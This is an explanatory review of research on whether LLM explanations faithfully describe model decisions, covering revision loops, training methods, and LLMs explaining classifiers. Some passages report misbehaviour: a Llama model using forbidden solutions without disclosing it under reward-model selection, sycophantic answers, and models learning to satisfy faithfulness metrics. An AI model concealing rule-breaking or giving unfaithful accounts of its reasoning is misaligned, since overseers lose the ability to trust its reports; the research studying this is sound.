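A written critique might be that the explanation lacks an example of what else the woman could be doing. The revision would then be longer but no better: "Someone who is sitting in a park is not necessarily resting, because she could be waiting for a friend."

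Now suppose the feedback is the list "secretly, resting, sitting, park, outdoors". The model might write, "The woman may be resting in the park, but nothing indicates that she is doing so secretly." This explanation passes and gives the reason that the change of answer indicates.

But the model could also use the list badly by writing, "The woman could be secretly waiting for a friend in the park, so she is not necessarily resting outdoors." This revision passes too, because it contains "secretly", but it repeats the original mistake. A revision explaining that nothing shows the woman hiding her rest would fail, because the test looks for the exact word.

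### Results and costs

Wang and Atanasova tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Falcon 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used 1,000 items from each of three datasets: e-SNLI, ECQA (multiple-choice commonsense questions) and ComVE (pairs of sentences, one of which violates common sense). As a further comparison, they had each model write 20 explanations and kept the most typical one.

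The table shows the share of explanations that are unfaithful, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The last column shows the number of model calls per item, inferred from the algorithm's steps and including the calls for the answer and the first explanation.

| Method | Unfaithful after one round | Unfaithful after three rounds | Calls for three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation, no revision | 54.81% | 54.81% | 2 |
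| Most typical of 20 explanations | 49.74% | 49.74% | 21 |
| Written critique | 50.64% | 47.58% | 8 |
| Prompted word list | 39.01% | 37.23% | 6 |
| Word list from attention | 38.48% | 36.02% | 5, plus reading the weights |
| Word list from integrated gradients | 38.80% | 36.30% | 5, plus the gradient steps |

The best method reduced unfaithfulness by 18.79 percentage points, or about a third. Results varied a lot between combinations of model and dataset. With attention feedback, Qwen's unfaithfulness rate on e-SNLI fell from 42.90% to 19.10%, while Llama's on ComVE fell only from 72.91% to 60.37%.

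The first round produced 16 of the nearly 19 points of improvement. Later rounds helped on average but sometimes made results worse. With attention feedback, Mistral's rate on ECQA rose from 40.34% after one round to 42.03% after three. A developer could therefore use the prompted list and stop after one round, which takes four calls, compared with two for an unrevised explanation. Integrated gradients need much more computation, because each of the 500 or 1,000 steps requires running the model, and they were no better than attention. Both methods also need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to an LLM rarely give.

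All these rates apply only to insertions that changed the answer, which were 2% to 15% of insertions, depending on the model and dataset. They don't directly measure explanations of unedited inputs.

### A better description or a better score

The revisions plausibly describe the decision better. If inserting a word changed the answer, an explanation that mentions the word includes at least one thing that affected the answer. A word list taken from attention or gradients comes from the computation that produced the answer, which the first explanation may not have reflected.

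But the feedback is a list of words for the model to mention, and the test checks whether it mentioned a certain word, so even a list with no information about the model would help. In an input of 20 different words, a random list of five would include the inserted word a quarter of the time. If the model used every word on the list, a quarter of the failing explanations would pass, and the average failure rate would fall from 54.81% to about 41%. The best real list lowered it to 36.02%.

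This is only a rough calculation, since inputs differ in length and models may not use every word. But none of the paper's baselines uses a random list, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on picking the right words. In a smaller experiment, Wang and Atanasova varied the length of the list from one to nine words, and unfaithfulness fell as the list got longer. This could be because longer lists cover more of the real influences, or simply because they lead explanations to mention more of the input.

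The lists also don't show whether a word counted for or against the answer. The program ranks words by the absolute value of their attributions, so a word that counted strongly against the answer ranks as high as one that counted equally strongly for it. Without the sign of each attribution, the model can misstate a word's role in the revision. Such an error doesn't affect the test result, as in the example of the woman secretly waiting for a friend.

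Longer explanations also have an advantage, because they have more chances to include the inserted word. Explanations got longer in every round with every kind of feedback. But length can't fully explain the improvement, because the written critiques led to the longest explanations and the smallest improvement.

Every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, so the evidence that the revisions describe the decision would be much stronger if they also scored better on a second test that doesn't resemble the feedback. Wang and Atanasova propose simulatability tests as future work.

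### Whether a model can find its own errors

Wang and Atanasova argue that a model is in the best position to judge its own explanation because only the model has access to its internal reasoning. The written critique tests this most directly, since the model gets no hint about what is wrong. It reduced unfaithfulness by 7.23 points, compared with 5.07 points for choosing the most typical of 20 explanations without any critique. For Falcon on e-SNLI, the critique slightly increased unfaithfulness, from 22.44% to 23.01%. These results are weak evidence that the models could find their own errors.

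The prompted word list did much better, nearly as well as the lists from attention and gradients. Wang and Atanasova conclude that language models have an inherent ability to identify the words that mattered. That may be right, but the model makes this list in a separate call, with only the input and its answer and no record of the earlier computation. It might reproduce much of that computation by reading the input again, or it might pick out words that would look important to anyone, such as the adverb "secretly".

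One way to test whether the improvement depends on self-knowledge would be to have a different model write the list and see whether it works just as well. An earlier method, Cross-Refine, uses a second LLM for feedback, but Wang and Atanasova note that it relied on human judgements of faithfulness, so its results don't answer this question.

### Rewriting in fact-checking

Fact-checking tools give a verdict on a claim along with an explanation, and several recent projects revise the explanation to fit the verdict. Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *REFLEX*, do this partly by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Their method is not purely a rewriting method, because it begins with training:

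1. Fine-tune a model (LLaMA-2-7B in the main comparison) on claims with verdicts and human explanations.
2. Find training claims on which either the original model or the fine-tuned one, but not both, gets the verdict right.
3. Use these claims to find directions in the activations that are linked to right or wrong verdicts.
4. While the model writes, push its activations along the direction that most raises the probability of the right verdict.
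5. Delete passages whose activations point the other way.

The method needed only 465 of these claims. On RAW-FC, a dataset from professional fact-checkers, steering raised the model's F1 score for verdicts, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 60.59 to 64.99. ChatGPT, as an LLM judge, also rated the explanations less misleading, at 1.79 instead of 1.90 (lower is better). Explanations that ChatGPT itself wrote when given the correct verdict scored 1.52.

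Kong and colleagues call this an improvement in faithfulness, by which they mean that the explanation agrees with the verdict and does not contradict itself. This addresses reasons that fail to support the output, but it doesn't show that the reasons determined the output. The last step could even make an explanation less faithful to the model's computation. If that computation contained evidence against the verdict, a passage about that evidence might be an accurate part of the explanation and a useful warning to the reader. Nobody could detect the loss of that passage from the judge's score, because explanations score higher when they agree with the verdict.

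Writing an explanation to match a given verdict doesn't necessarily improve its reasoning. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes full fact-checking articles. When the developers put the verdict in the prompt, the average of four scores rose from 0.313 to 0.430. Nearly all of the gain came from better use of citations, and there was no clear evidence that the articles' reasoning came closer to the fact-checkers' conclusions.

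Other systems base the critique on outside evidence. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), an LLM compares each explanation with the source material. It must quote the exact words that are wrong and suggest a repair, or report that essential evidence is missing. This is easier than the critique in Wang and Atanasova's loop because the LLM can read the sources but not the model's earlier computation. The comparison can catch false statements about the evidence, but it doesn't test whether the evidence determined the verdict.

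Revision can also make correct text wrong. Two systems that revise answers have safeguards against this that could also be used for explanations. *Kestrel* (2026), for models that answer questions about images, allows a correction only when a check of the individual claims gives a confident result with cited evidence. In *CounterRefine* (2026), the model must choose between keeping and revising its answer, and a program rejects any revision whose wording has no basis in the quoted evidence. A false revision could still pass if it used words from the evidence, because this rule compares words, as Ye and Durrett's overlap score does.

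## Training models to give more faithful explanations

Revising an explanation doesn't change the model's weights, so the model will make the same errors next time and need the same extra calls to fix them. Training could prevent these errors. Ordinary training on human explanations doesn't prevent them, because it rewards a model for sounding like a person. Newer methods therefore add information to the training about how the explained model behaves or what it computes.

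### Building important words into the model

The revision loop with word lists puts the important words into the prompt. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, put them into the network instead. Their method, G-TEx, has four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict labels only.
2. Use its attention weights to find the parts of the input that mattered most for the label. These can be single words, pairs of words (one from each half of the input) or pairs of phrases.
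3. Turn them into a graph, with every piece of the input as a node and lines between the selected ones.
4. Insert an extra layer, a graph neural network, into the part of the model that reads the input. Then train the whole model to output the label and a human-written explanation.

Inside the model, a list of numbers h represents each word v. In the main version, the extra layer replaces it with

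h′_v = σ(W [h_v ; average of h_u over all words u connected to v]).

The semicolon means the two lists are joined end to end, W holds weights learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. For the premise "A woman is sitting in a park" and the hypothesis "A woman is resting outdoors", the graph might connect "park" with "outdoors". Each word's representation would then contain information about the other word, which should make the model more likely to mention that a park is outdoors.

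The training objective does not reward faithfulness. The model learns to imitate human explanations, as in earlier work, and only the graph contains information about the decision. That information comes from the label-only model of step 1, but the explanation accompanies the final model's label. If the two models produce different labels, the graph may emphasise the wrong words.

Yuan and colleagues tested G-TEx on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA with T5-large and BART-large, both small by current standards. The baselines were the same model fine-tuned without the graph and one that received the important words as a list in its input. Yuan and colleagues scored the explanations with the same kind of inserted-word test as Wang and Atanasova, inserting only adjectives.

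The table shows some of the results. The first column of percentages is inferred by dividing the last column by the middle one.

| Model, dataset and method | Inputs whose label changed | Of these, inputs with an unfaithful explanation | Unfaithful explanations among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI, no graph | 37% | 47.70% | 17.68% |
| T5, e-SNLI, phrase pairs | 30% | 33.25% | 10.08% |
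| T5, ComVE, no graph | 75% | 92.37% | 68.96% |
| T5, ComVE, single words | 63% | 90.53% | 57.48% |
| T5, ComVE, word pairs | 88% | 87.47% | 76.94% |
| BART, ComVE, no graph | 77% | 91.09% | 70.50% |
| BART, ComVE, single words | 66% | 87.91% | 58.32% |

The largest gain that Yuan and colleagues report is 12.18 percentage points, for BART on ComVE. Most of it arose because inserting random adjectives changed the model's label less often, which left fewer chances for an explanation to fail. If the label had changed as often as before, the gain would have been about 2.5 points. Being less easily confused by random adjectives improves the model, but it doesn't make the explanations more faithful.

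The improvement on e-SNLI is more convincing, because by the same calculation better explanations account for more than 5 of T5's 7.6 points. The graph also worked better there than the list of words in the input (10.08% against 13.19% for phrase pairs), so giving the model the words does not explain the whole gain. With word pairs on ComVE, the explanations mentioned the inserted word slightly more often, but the label changed much more often, so the overall rate got worse.

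Sun, who worked on G-TEx, acknowledges that its benefits depend on the model and the task. It is also hard to apply to today's LLMs, most of which have no separate part for processing the input. CLUE, a later method from the same group, needs no retraining. It uses pairs of phrases that agree or conflict to explain why a fact-checking model is uncertain. One version strengthens the model's attention to these phrases, and another lists them in the prompt. The attention version was more faithful, but people found the prompt version more helpful.

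### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

G-TEx never checks whether an explanation is right about the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, make that check part of the training. They apply it to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, not to post-hoc explanations. The main version works as follows:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The counterfactual input is the question without the cue.
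2. Run the model on both inputs.
3. Give a second LLM, the simulator, both inputs and the model's reasoning and answer for the version with the cue. The simulator predicts the model's answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning until the simulator gets it right, with at most ten attempts.
5. Train the model on the good and bad examples, then repeat the whole process for up to six rounds.

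The training signal is

F = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise,

where g is the simulator, x the input with the cue, r the reasoning, y the answer, x′ the counterfactual input and y′ the model's real answer to it. Training then minimises

L = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε).

The first term makes reasoning that led to a correct prediction (r⁺) more likely, and the second makes reasoning that led to a wrong one (r⁻) less likely. R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator relative to when it saw only the answer. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, so bad examples count less than good ones. ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

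In one example, a woman asks whether it was a big deal that she ate her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answers "no", but without her opinion it answers "yes". In its reasoning before training, the model noted her opinion but justified the answer by calling the offence minor. After training, it called her behaviour inconsiderate and then stated that it would adjust its answer to her view. The answer is just as sycophantic as before, but readers can now see from the reasoning that her opinion influenced it. Hase and Potts deliberately don't penalise the model for following cues such as her opinion.

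On sentence pairs from SNLI, the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator could identify rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model that always blamed the cue would also get a high detection rate. For other tests, Hase and Potts combine the two rates into one score:

G-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

The improvement carried over to cues that were not in the training data. On general-knowledge questions with such cues, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model rose from 35% to 70%. The improvement also carried over to new subjects. After training on general-knowledge questions, the smaller gpt-oss-20b improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including one of medical questions. Simply instructing a model to reason faithfully helped much less.

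The method did little for cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. The score for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. This suggests that the model had not learned a general skill of reporting what influences its answers.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied counterfactual inputs. An LLM wrote these by making changes such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question. The simulator's accuracy on SNLI rose by only about two points. They found no transfer between this kind of training and training with cues.

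### Training a model to report experiments on itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, leave out the simulator. They run an experiment on a model M, write down the result as a sentence, and train an explainer to produce that sentence:

L = −E_q [log p(T(M, q) | q)].

Here q is a question about M, and T(M, q) is the answer that the experiment gives. In one task, researchers add a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question. The explainer must state whether removing the hint would change M's answer and, if so, to what. They chose the prompts so that the hint changed the answer about half the time.

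After being trained to explain an untrained copy of itself, Qwen3-8B got both parts right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% before the training. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same results about Qwen, got both parts right in 58.1% of cases.

Llama's score gives an idea of how much an explainer can learn about a model from the outside, for instance that hints have more effect on hard questions. Qwen scored 25 points higher, which suggests that it also used information about its own workings. Qwen doesn't seem to be simply the better learner, because Llama did better than Qwen in another task where Llama was the model being explained.

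These explanations are narrow. A correct description of how the model would answer without the hint identifies one cause of its answer, but not why the model relied on the hint or what else affected the answer. However, anyone can check the description by removing the hint and running the model again.

### Learning the metric instead of the decision

All these training signals are proxies for faithfulness, and a model may learn to score well on them without describing its decisions any better. In counterfactual simulation training, the simulator needs only enough information to predict one other answer. For the donut question, one sentence saying that the model followed the user's opinion is enough, even if the moral reasoning before it played no part in the decision. The rewriting step makes this more likely, because the prompt instructs the model to state explicitly that the cue influenced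 it.

Training can make explanations less faithful if the reward depends only on how they read. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, but told it not to use the solutions. A reward model, trained to score responses as people would, then picked the best of 16. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

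Part of the rise in accuracy may reflect the reward model's ability to recognise correct solutions. But the reward model also created a clear incentive to break the rule without disclosing it, because it gave high scores to correct answers, gave lower scores to those that disclosed a violation, and couldn't detect undisclosed violations. Training on the reward model's preferences had a similar effect in most comparisons. To counter this, Ferreira and colleagues replace the solution with an unrelated one, check whether the model's answer changes, and add the result to the reward model's input. They report that this made misleading explanations less common in their two test settings.

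Sun's thesis cites another paper for the broader point that training on a proxy doesn't guarantee a match with the model's computation. In that paper, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, train models so that the same input words matter for the answer and for the explanation. For each question, the model gives an answer and five explanations of it. A program calculates how much each input word contributed to each of these texts, and then compares the ranking of the words for the answer with their ranking for each explanation:

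ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (m(m² − 1)).

Here m is the number of words and d_i is the difference between word i's two ranks. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The explanations with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and training makes the model favour the higher-scoring one.

For Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA, the average score rose from 0.182 to 0.206. Models trained on one dataset also improved on others, by roughly 10% to 14% of their original score. The contrast between good and bad explanations was essential, since training only on the best ones lowered the average to 0.107.

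The gains mostly disappeared when Admoni and colleagues measured the words' contributions with integrated gradients instead of LIME, their main method. LIME blanks out random sets of words and estimates each word's effect from the changes in the model's output. Training with either method brought little improvement as measured by the other. The two methods picked the same best explanation for only about 20% of questions, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would on average agree just as much, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate.

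They conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. Even if correct, this gives a developer no reason to believe that either ranking identifies the more faithful explanation. They also argue that their models didn't exploit quirks of LIME, because cosine similarity, another measure, improved even though they hadn't trained on it. This is weak evidence, because the cosine compares the same LIME numbers in a different way, so a quirk of LIME could raise both scores. The largest improvement in the cosine, 92.8%, was also small in absolute terms, from about 0.011 to 0.021 on a scale that ends at 1.

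### Evaluating on metrics left out of training

A better reply to the objection is to train on one metric and evaluate on metrics that work differently. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this systematically in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question-answering datasets. They had each model write several chains of thought per question, then trained it to prefer the one that scored best on a chosen metric.

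Four of their metrics measure how the answer changes when they cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols or paraphrase its beginning. Only the paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged. A fifth metric, which they used only for evaluation, compares how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the reasoning, much as Admoni and colleagues do. The last metric makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step at a time and counts how often this changes the answer.

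| Metric used in training | Metric used in evaluation | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the reasoning | A different alteration, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| Altering the reasoning | A different alteration, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| Altering the reasoning | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Altering the reasoning or comparing word contributions | 47 of 55 |

If training on one metric did not affect another, about half of the cases would improve by chance. Compared with that, transfer between different alterations was modest, while transfer to and from unlearning was much better. So the models usually learned more than how to satisfy the metric they were trained on. But the counts include very small improvements. For example, training on the metric with meaningless symbols raised the unlearning score on OpenBookQA by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this was about 83% of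 the gain from training on unlearning directly.

Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the more reliable target for training. However, Sun's thesis mentions a study in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially, so a high score may partly reflect damage to the model. All of these metrics are proxies, so they could agree because they share a flaw.

### When the decision changes to fit the explanation

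Training can also make explanations and decisions match by changing the decisions. Admoni and colleagues partly separated this effect from changes in the explanations by having the trained model explain the original model's answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA, this preserved most of the gain (0.202, compared with 0.206 when the trained model explained its own answers). For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it preserved almost none. The score was 0.225 before training, 0.227 when the trained model explained the original model's answers, and 0.247 when it explained its own. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, so it may have given mostly the same answers but relied on different words to reach them.

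Hase and Potts tried to keep answers stable by including many of the model's original answers to counterfactual inputs in the training data. This worked with cues, but with the more varied counterfactual inputs, the simulator's predictions improved on two of four datasets because the model's answers became easier to predict, even for a simulator that did not read the reasoning.

Whether such a change is welcome depends on what the explanation is for. Ferreira and colleagues also told a model to choose "his" or "her" for a toolmaker without relying on stereotypes about professions. Suppose the model picks "his" because of the stereotype but says it ignored the profession. Training could change the explanation to mention the stereotype, but it would be better to make the model ignore the profession. Li and colleagues suggest using explanations this way, as descriptions of how a model ought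 to behave, even if they are inaccurate at first.

The same change would be a mistake in an audit. If a bank wants to know why a model rejected loan applications last year, explanations from a retrained model that decides differently won't answer the question, even if they are faithful to the new model's decisions. The bank would need to keep the old model unchanged and train a separate copy to explain it, as Li and colleagues did with Qwen. A separate copy can't be used this way when the reasoning comes before the answer, because changing the reasoning can change the answer.

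### Models with a known decision rule

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about proxies by training a model to follow a decision rule they have set. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person's preferences were a set of randomly generated weights, one for each attribute of the options. When choosing an apartment, for example, one person might care a lot about size and slightly dislike high floors. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

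Because the weights are random, a model can't report them correctly by guessing what people usually like. Both models still reported them with moderate accuracy before any training in self-description. The researchers then trained the models to report the weights for 50 of the people and kept the other 50 for testing, where memorising the right reports doesn't help.

The correct answers in this training were the weights that the researchers had intended, which may differ from those that the models had actually learned. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar set-up but defines faithfulness as

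corr(p̂, p̃),

the correlation between the weights that best fit the model's choices (p̂) and the weights that it reports (p̃). Suppose the researchers intended a strong preference for large apartments, but the model learned only a weak one. A report of a strong preference would match the intended rule and still be unfaithful, because the model doesn't choose that way.

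## Scoring an LLM's explanations of another model

Researchers don't need to train a decision rule into a model if the model is simple enough for them to read off the rule it already has. A logistic regression calculates the probability p of an outcome from an input's features x₁ to x_m:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_m x_m.

In a logistic regression, the coefficients β₁ to β_m determine how strongly the output responds to each feature. If an LLM explains the regression by naming its most important features, a program can compare those features with the coefficients. This tests whether the explanation is faithful to the regression, but not whether it is factually correct, since the regression may rely on features that have nothing to do with the real outcome.

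Kroeger, Ley and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models as explainers of this kind in *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (2023, revised 2024). The models being explained were small classifiers, some logistic regressions and others neural networks. They used tables of data to predict whether a blood donor would return, a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, a credit card holder would default, or someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The main explainer was GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

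### The three prompts

GPT-4 could not look inside the classifiers or find out what the features meant, because the prompts called them A, B, C and so on. What else it learned depended on the prompt:

- **Perturb:** A program makes small random changes to the input's features and runs the classifier on the results. The prompt lists 16 of these changes with their effects on the output, and asks for a ranking of the most important features.
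- **Perturb and guide:** The prompt adds instructions to the same kind of list. For each feature, GPT-4 must compare the cases where it increased with those where it decreased, rate its importance from 0 to 100, and insert it into a running ranking.
- **Explain:** The prompt contains a few other inputs, the classifier's outputs for them, and rankings that an existing attribution method has produced. GPT-4 must write a similar ranking for a new input.

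GPT-4's task in the two perturbation prompts is much like LIME's, except that LIME fits a linear model to the results (normally 1,000 of them in this study), while GPT-4 had to find the pattern by reading. Longer lists made GPT-4's rankings worse, but not LIME's. GPT-4 did better when the list gave the changes themselves instead of the changed values, probably because it did not have to subtract.

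### The four metrics

Two of the metrics compare the k most important features in the LLM's ranking with the k most important features in the true one:

feature agreement = features that are in both lists ÷ k

rank agreement = features that are in the same position in both lists ÷ k

Suppose the true order is A, C, B and the LLM's order is A, B, D. Both lists contain A and B, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only A is in the same position, so rank agreement is 1/3.

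A neural network has no simple coefficients that would provide a true order. Kroeger and colleagues therefore also used two prediction gaps, which measure effects on the output. For the prediction gap on important features (PGI), a program adds small random amounts to the top k features, leaves the others alone, and averages the size of the change in the output:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|.

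Here f(x) is the output for the original input and f(x′) is the output for a changed one. If the original output is 0.80 and three changed inputs give 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85, the gap is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.117. The rise to 0.85 adds to the gap, as the two falls do, because the direction of each change is ignored. The real calculation used 10,000 changed inputs.

The prediction gap on unimportant features has the same formula, but the program changes only the features outside the top k. If this gave outputs of 0.79, 0.82 and 0.80, the gap would be 0.01. A good ranking has a large gap on important features and a small one on unimportant features.

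Neither gap has a fixed scale, so a gap is hard to interpret without another method's gap for the same classifier. For the logistic regression on blood donors, for example, the gap on important features was only 0.042 even for the best rankings.

### Results for GPT-4

The table shows rank agreement for the logistic regressions, averaged over 100 inputs per dataset. Each figure combines the scores for the top one, two and three features.

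| Method | Blood donors | Defendants | Credit cards | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| LIME | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| GPT-4, perturb and guide | 0.742 | 0.275 | 0.594 | 0.622 |
| SHAP | 0.556 | 0.217 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Random order | 0.232 | 0.127 | 0.095 | 0.053 |

Gradients measure how quickly the output changes as each feature changes, and SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the features. The near-perfect scores of gradients and LIME are unsurprising, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients and LIME fits a linear model to a function that is already almost linear.

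GPT-4 clearly beat chance and SHAP on this test but scored well below LIME. It came much closer to LIME on the prediction gaps. For a neural network that classifies defendants, GPT-4's gap on important features was 0.146, compared with 0.149 for LIME and gradients, 0.122 for SHAP and 0.092 for a random order. Kroeger and colleagues conclude that LLMs perform on par with existing methods, which fits the prediction gaps better than the table above.

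The two kinds of metric can disagree sharply about the same classifier. For the logistic regression on defendants, the rankings with a rank agreement of only 0.275 had a prediction gap of 0.103, close to the 0.106 for gradients. With the plain perturbation prompt, GPT-4 named the true top feature in about 1% of cases, while a random order did so in 13%. Kroeger and colleagues explain that GPT-4 fell back on alphabetical order when features were almost equally important. Such a mix-up counts as a complete miss in the agreement metrics, but it barely affects the prediction gap because the output hardly changes. The gaps seem fairer here, since a user loses little by hearing about a feature that matters almost as much as the top one.

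The "explain" prompt produced the highest agreement. With four examples, GPT-4 closely matched the rankings of whichever method had supplied them. When the rankings came from gradients, its rank agreement was 0.990 for defendants and 0.801 for income. But a logistic regression has the same coefficients for every input, so the true ranking never changes. GPT-4 could have scored well by copying the order from the examples without analysing the new input.

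### The script that reads the last line

The perturbation prompts instructed GPT-4 to explain its reasoning and then give only the ranking on the last line. A script extracted that line, and nothing else was scored. The scores therefore apply to GPT-4's feature attributions, not to the natural-language explanations that preceded them.

Sample replies in the paper show how much this leaves out. In one about income, GPT-4 wrote that the data did not allow an accurate answer and that any choice would be "purely speculative". It then gave the ranking D, F, G, J, K, while the true order begins D, C, I, E, F. For the top three features, both feature agreement and rank agreement are 1/3, the same as they would be without the caveat, although a person reading the whole reply would have known not to rely on it.

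The warning was also too pessimistic, and the metrics don't measure that error either. In every example the paper prints from this prompt, the output was 1 when D had increased and 0 when D had decreased, so there was good evidence for putting D first.

In a reply about blood donors, GPT-4 gave the correct ranking A, C, B, D. It wrote that the output was clearly related to A and C, and less clearly to B and D. It gave no reason for putting B ahead of D and may have ordered them alphabetically, but the ranking still gets full marks.

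Another reply about blood donors gave the wrong ranking, A, B, C, D. GPT-4 justified B's second place by writing that the output tended to decrease when B decreased. That seems true of the examples, but it is misleading about the classifier. In at least 11 of the examples, A and B changed in opposite directions, so A alone could have produced the pattern.

Like Wang and Atanasova's inserted-word test, the metrics don't measure whether an explanation gets the direction of an effect right. GPT-4 could say that a feature made a donor more likely to return when it made them less likely, and still get the same score.

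With the plain perturbation prompt, the script found no usable ranking in about 5% of GPT-4's replies. For the logistic regression on income, the share was 18%. Kroeger and colleagues classify all of these as "bad replies", including those in which GPT-4 wrote that it did not have enough information. With 16 examples and 13 features, saying so could sometimes be the most accurate reply.

No people took part in the experiment. The results therefore can't show whether anyone would understand GPT-4's explanations or make better decisions with them.

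### Changed inputs that could not exist

The perturbation prompts and the prediction gaps both rely on changed inputs, which may be unrealistic. Some features of the defendants are either 0 or 1, but the changed inputs contain values such as 1.012 and −0.108. The classifier was not trained on such values, so it may respond to them differently than to real defendants' data.

The changes are also small. They can show the effect of changing a 0 to 0.1 but not to 1, which is the only change that could occur in reality. A neural network can respond very differently to the two. Small changes also favour gradients, which measure the response to such changes. SHAP instead compares the output with a baseline, so its lower scores may partly reflect a different notion of importance.

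### Two true rankings for the same model

Agreement metrics require a known true ranking of the features, and even a logistic regression has more than one. Kroeger and colleagues ranked the features by their coefficients. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, ranked them by β_j x_j, the coefficient multiplied by the person's value for that feature.

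Suppose a model of loan defaults has a coefficient of 2 for past bankruptcies and 0.5 for recent credit inquiries, and a borrower has no bankruptcies and three inquiries. Bankruptcies would change the score most per unit, but they contribute 0 to this borrower's score, while inquiries contribute 1.5. A lender who told the borrower that bankruptcies were the main reason for a rejection would be describing the coefficients correctly but giving an absurd reason, because the borrower has none.

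The definition of the true top feature can reverse a method's score. Kroeger and colleagues also tested input times gradient, which for a logistic regression ranks features in the same order as β_j x_j. It found the top feature by their definition in only 2% of cases for income, but by Geng and colleagues' definition it would have been right essentially every time.

Contributions have their own weakness, because they depend on where a feature's scale starts. FICO credit scores start at 300, so they contribute a lot for every borrower unless the developers rescale the scores. In a reference ranking from Geng and colleagues, the top two features are the borrower's highest and lowest FICO scores, which are typically four points apart in their data.

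### LLMs as explainers of credit decisions

Geng and colleagues used 39,239 loans from LendingClub, an online lender, with 24 features that kept their real names. They had GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash explain a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. For the XGBoost model, they used SHAP's ranking of the features as the reference.

In one experiment, the prompt contained the reference ranking and the LLM only had to copy it. The LLM made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, changing "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

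In another, the LLM received a borrower's data and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four most important features itself. Lenders' explanations also tend to focus on a few main reasons. The table shows feature agreement for these four. Some prompts included two solved examples, for the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk.

| LLM | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
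|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Choosing four of the 24 features at random would give an average of 4/24, or about 0.167. Without examples, Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the logistic regression, and the best result for either model was only slightly above it.

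These results are consistent with the earlier ones for GPT-4, because the perturbation prompts contained evidence of how the classifier behaved, while these prompts contained only one input and its output. An LLM could only guess from its general knowledge of lending. Geng and colleagues also warn that LLMs may choose plausible risk factors that don't reflect the model. For example, a low debt-to-income ratio is a sensible reason to approve a loan, but this model may have given it little weight.

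Two solved examples helped most with the logistic regression. Its coefficients are the same for every borrower, so one borrower's example is useful for the next. SHAP's rankings for XGBoost vary more between borrowers, and two extreme cases are a poor guide to the rest.

Geng and colleagues recommend using an established method to calculate the attribution and an LLM to put it into words. This seems reasonable, but their prompts allowed only a list of feature names, so they did not test whether the LLM could write accurate sentences about the attribution, which is much harder than copying a list correctly. The LLM could still get the direction of a feature's effect wrong or invent a cause, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect this. They also did not measure any outcomes for users.

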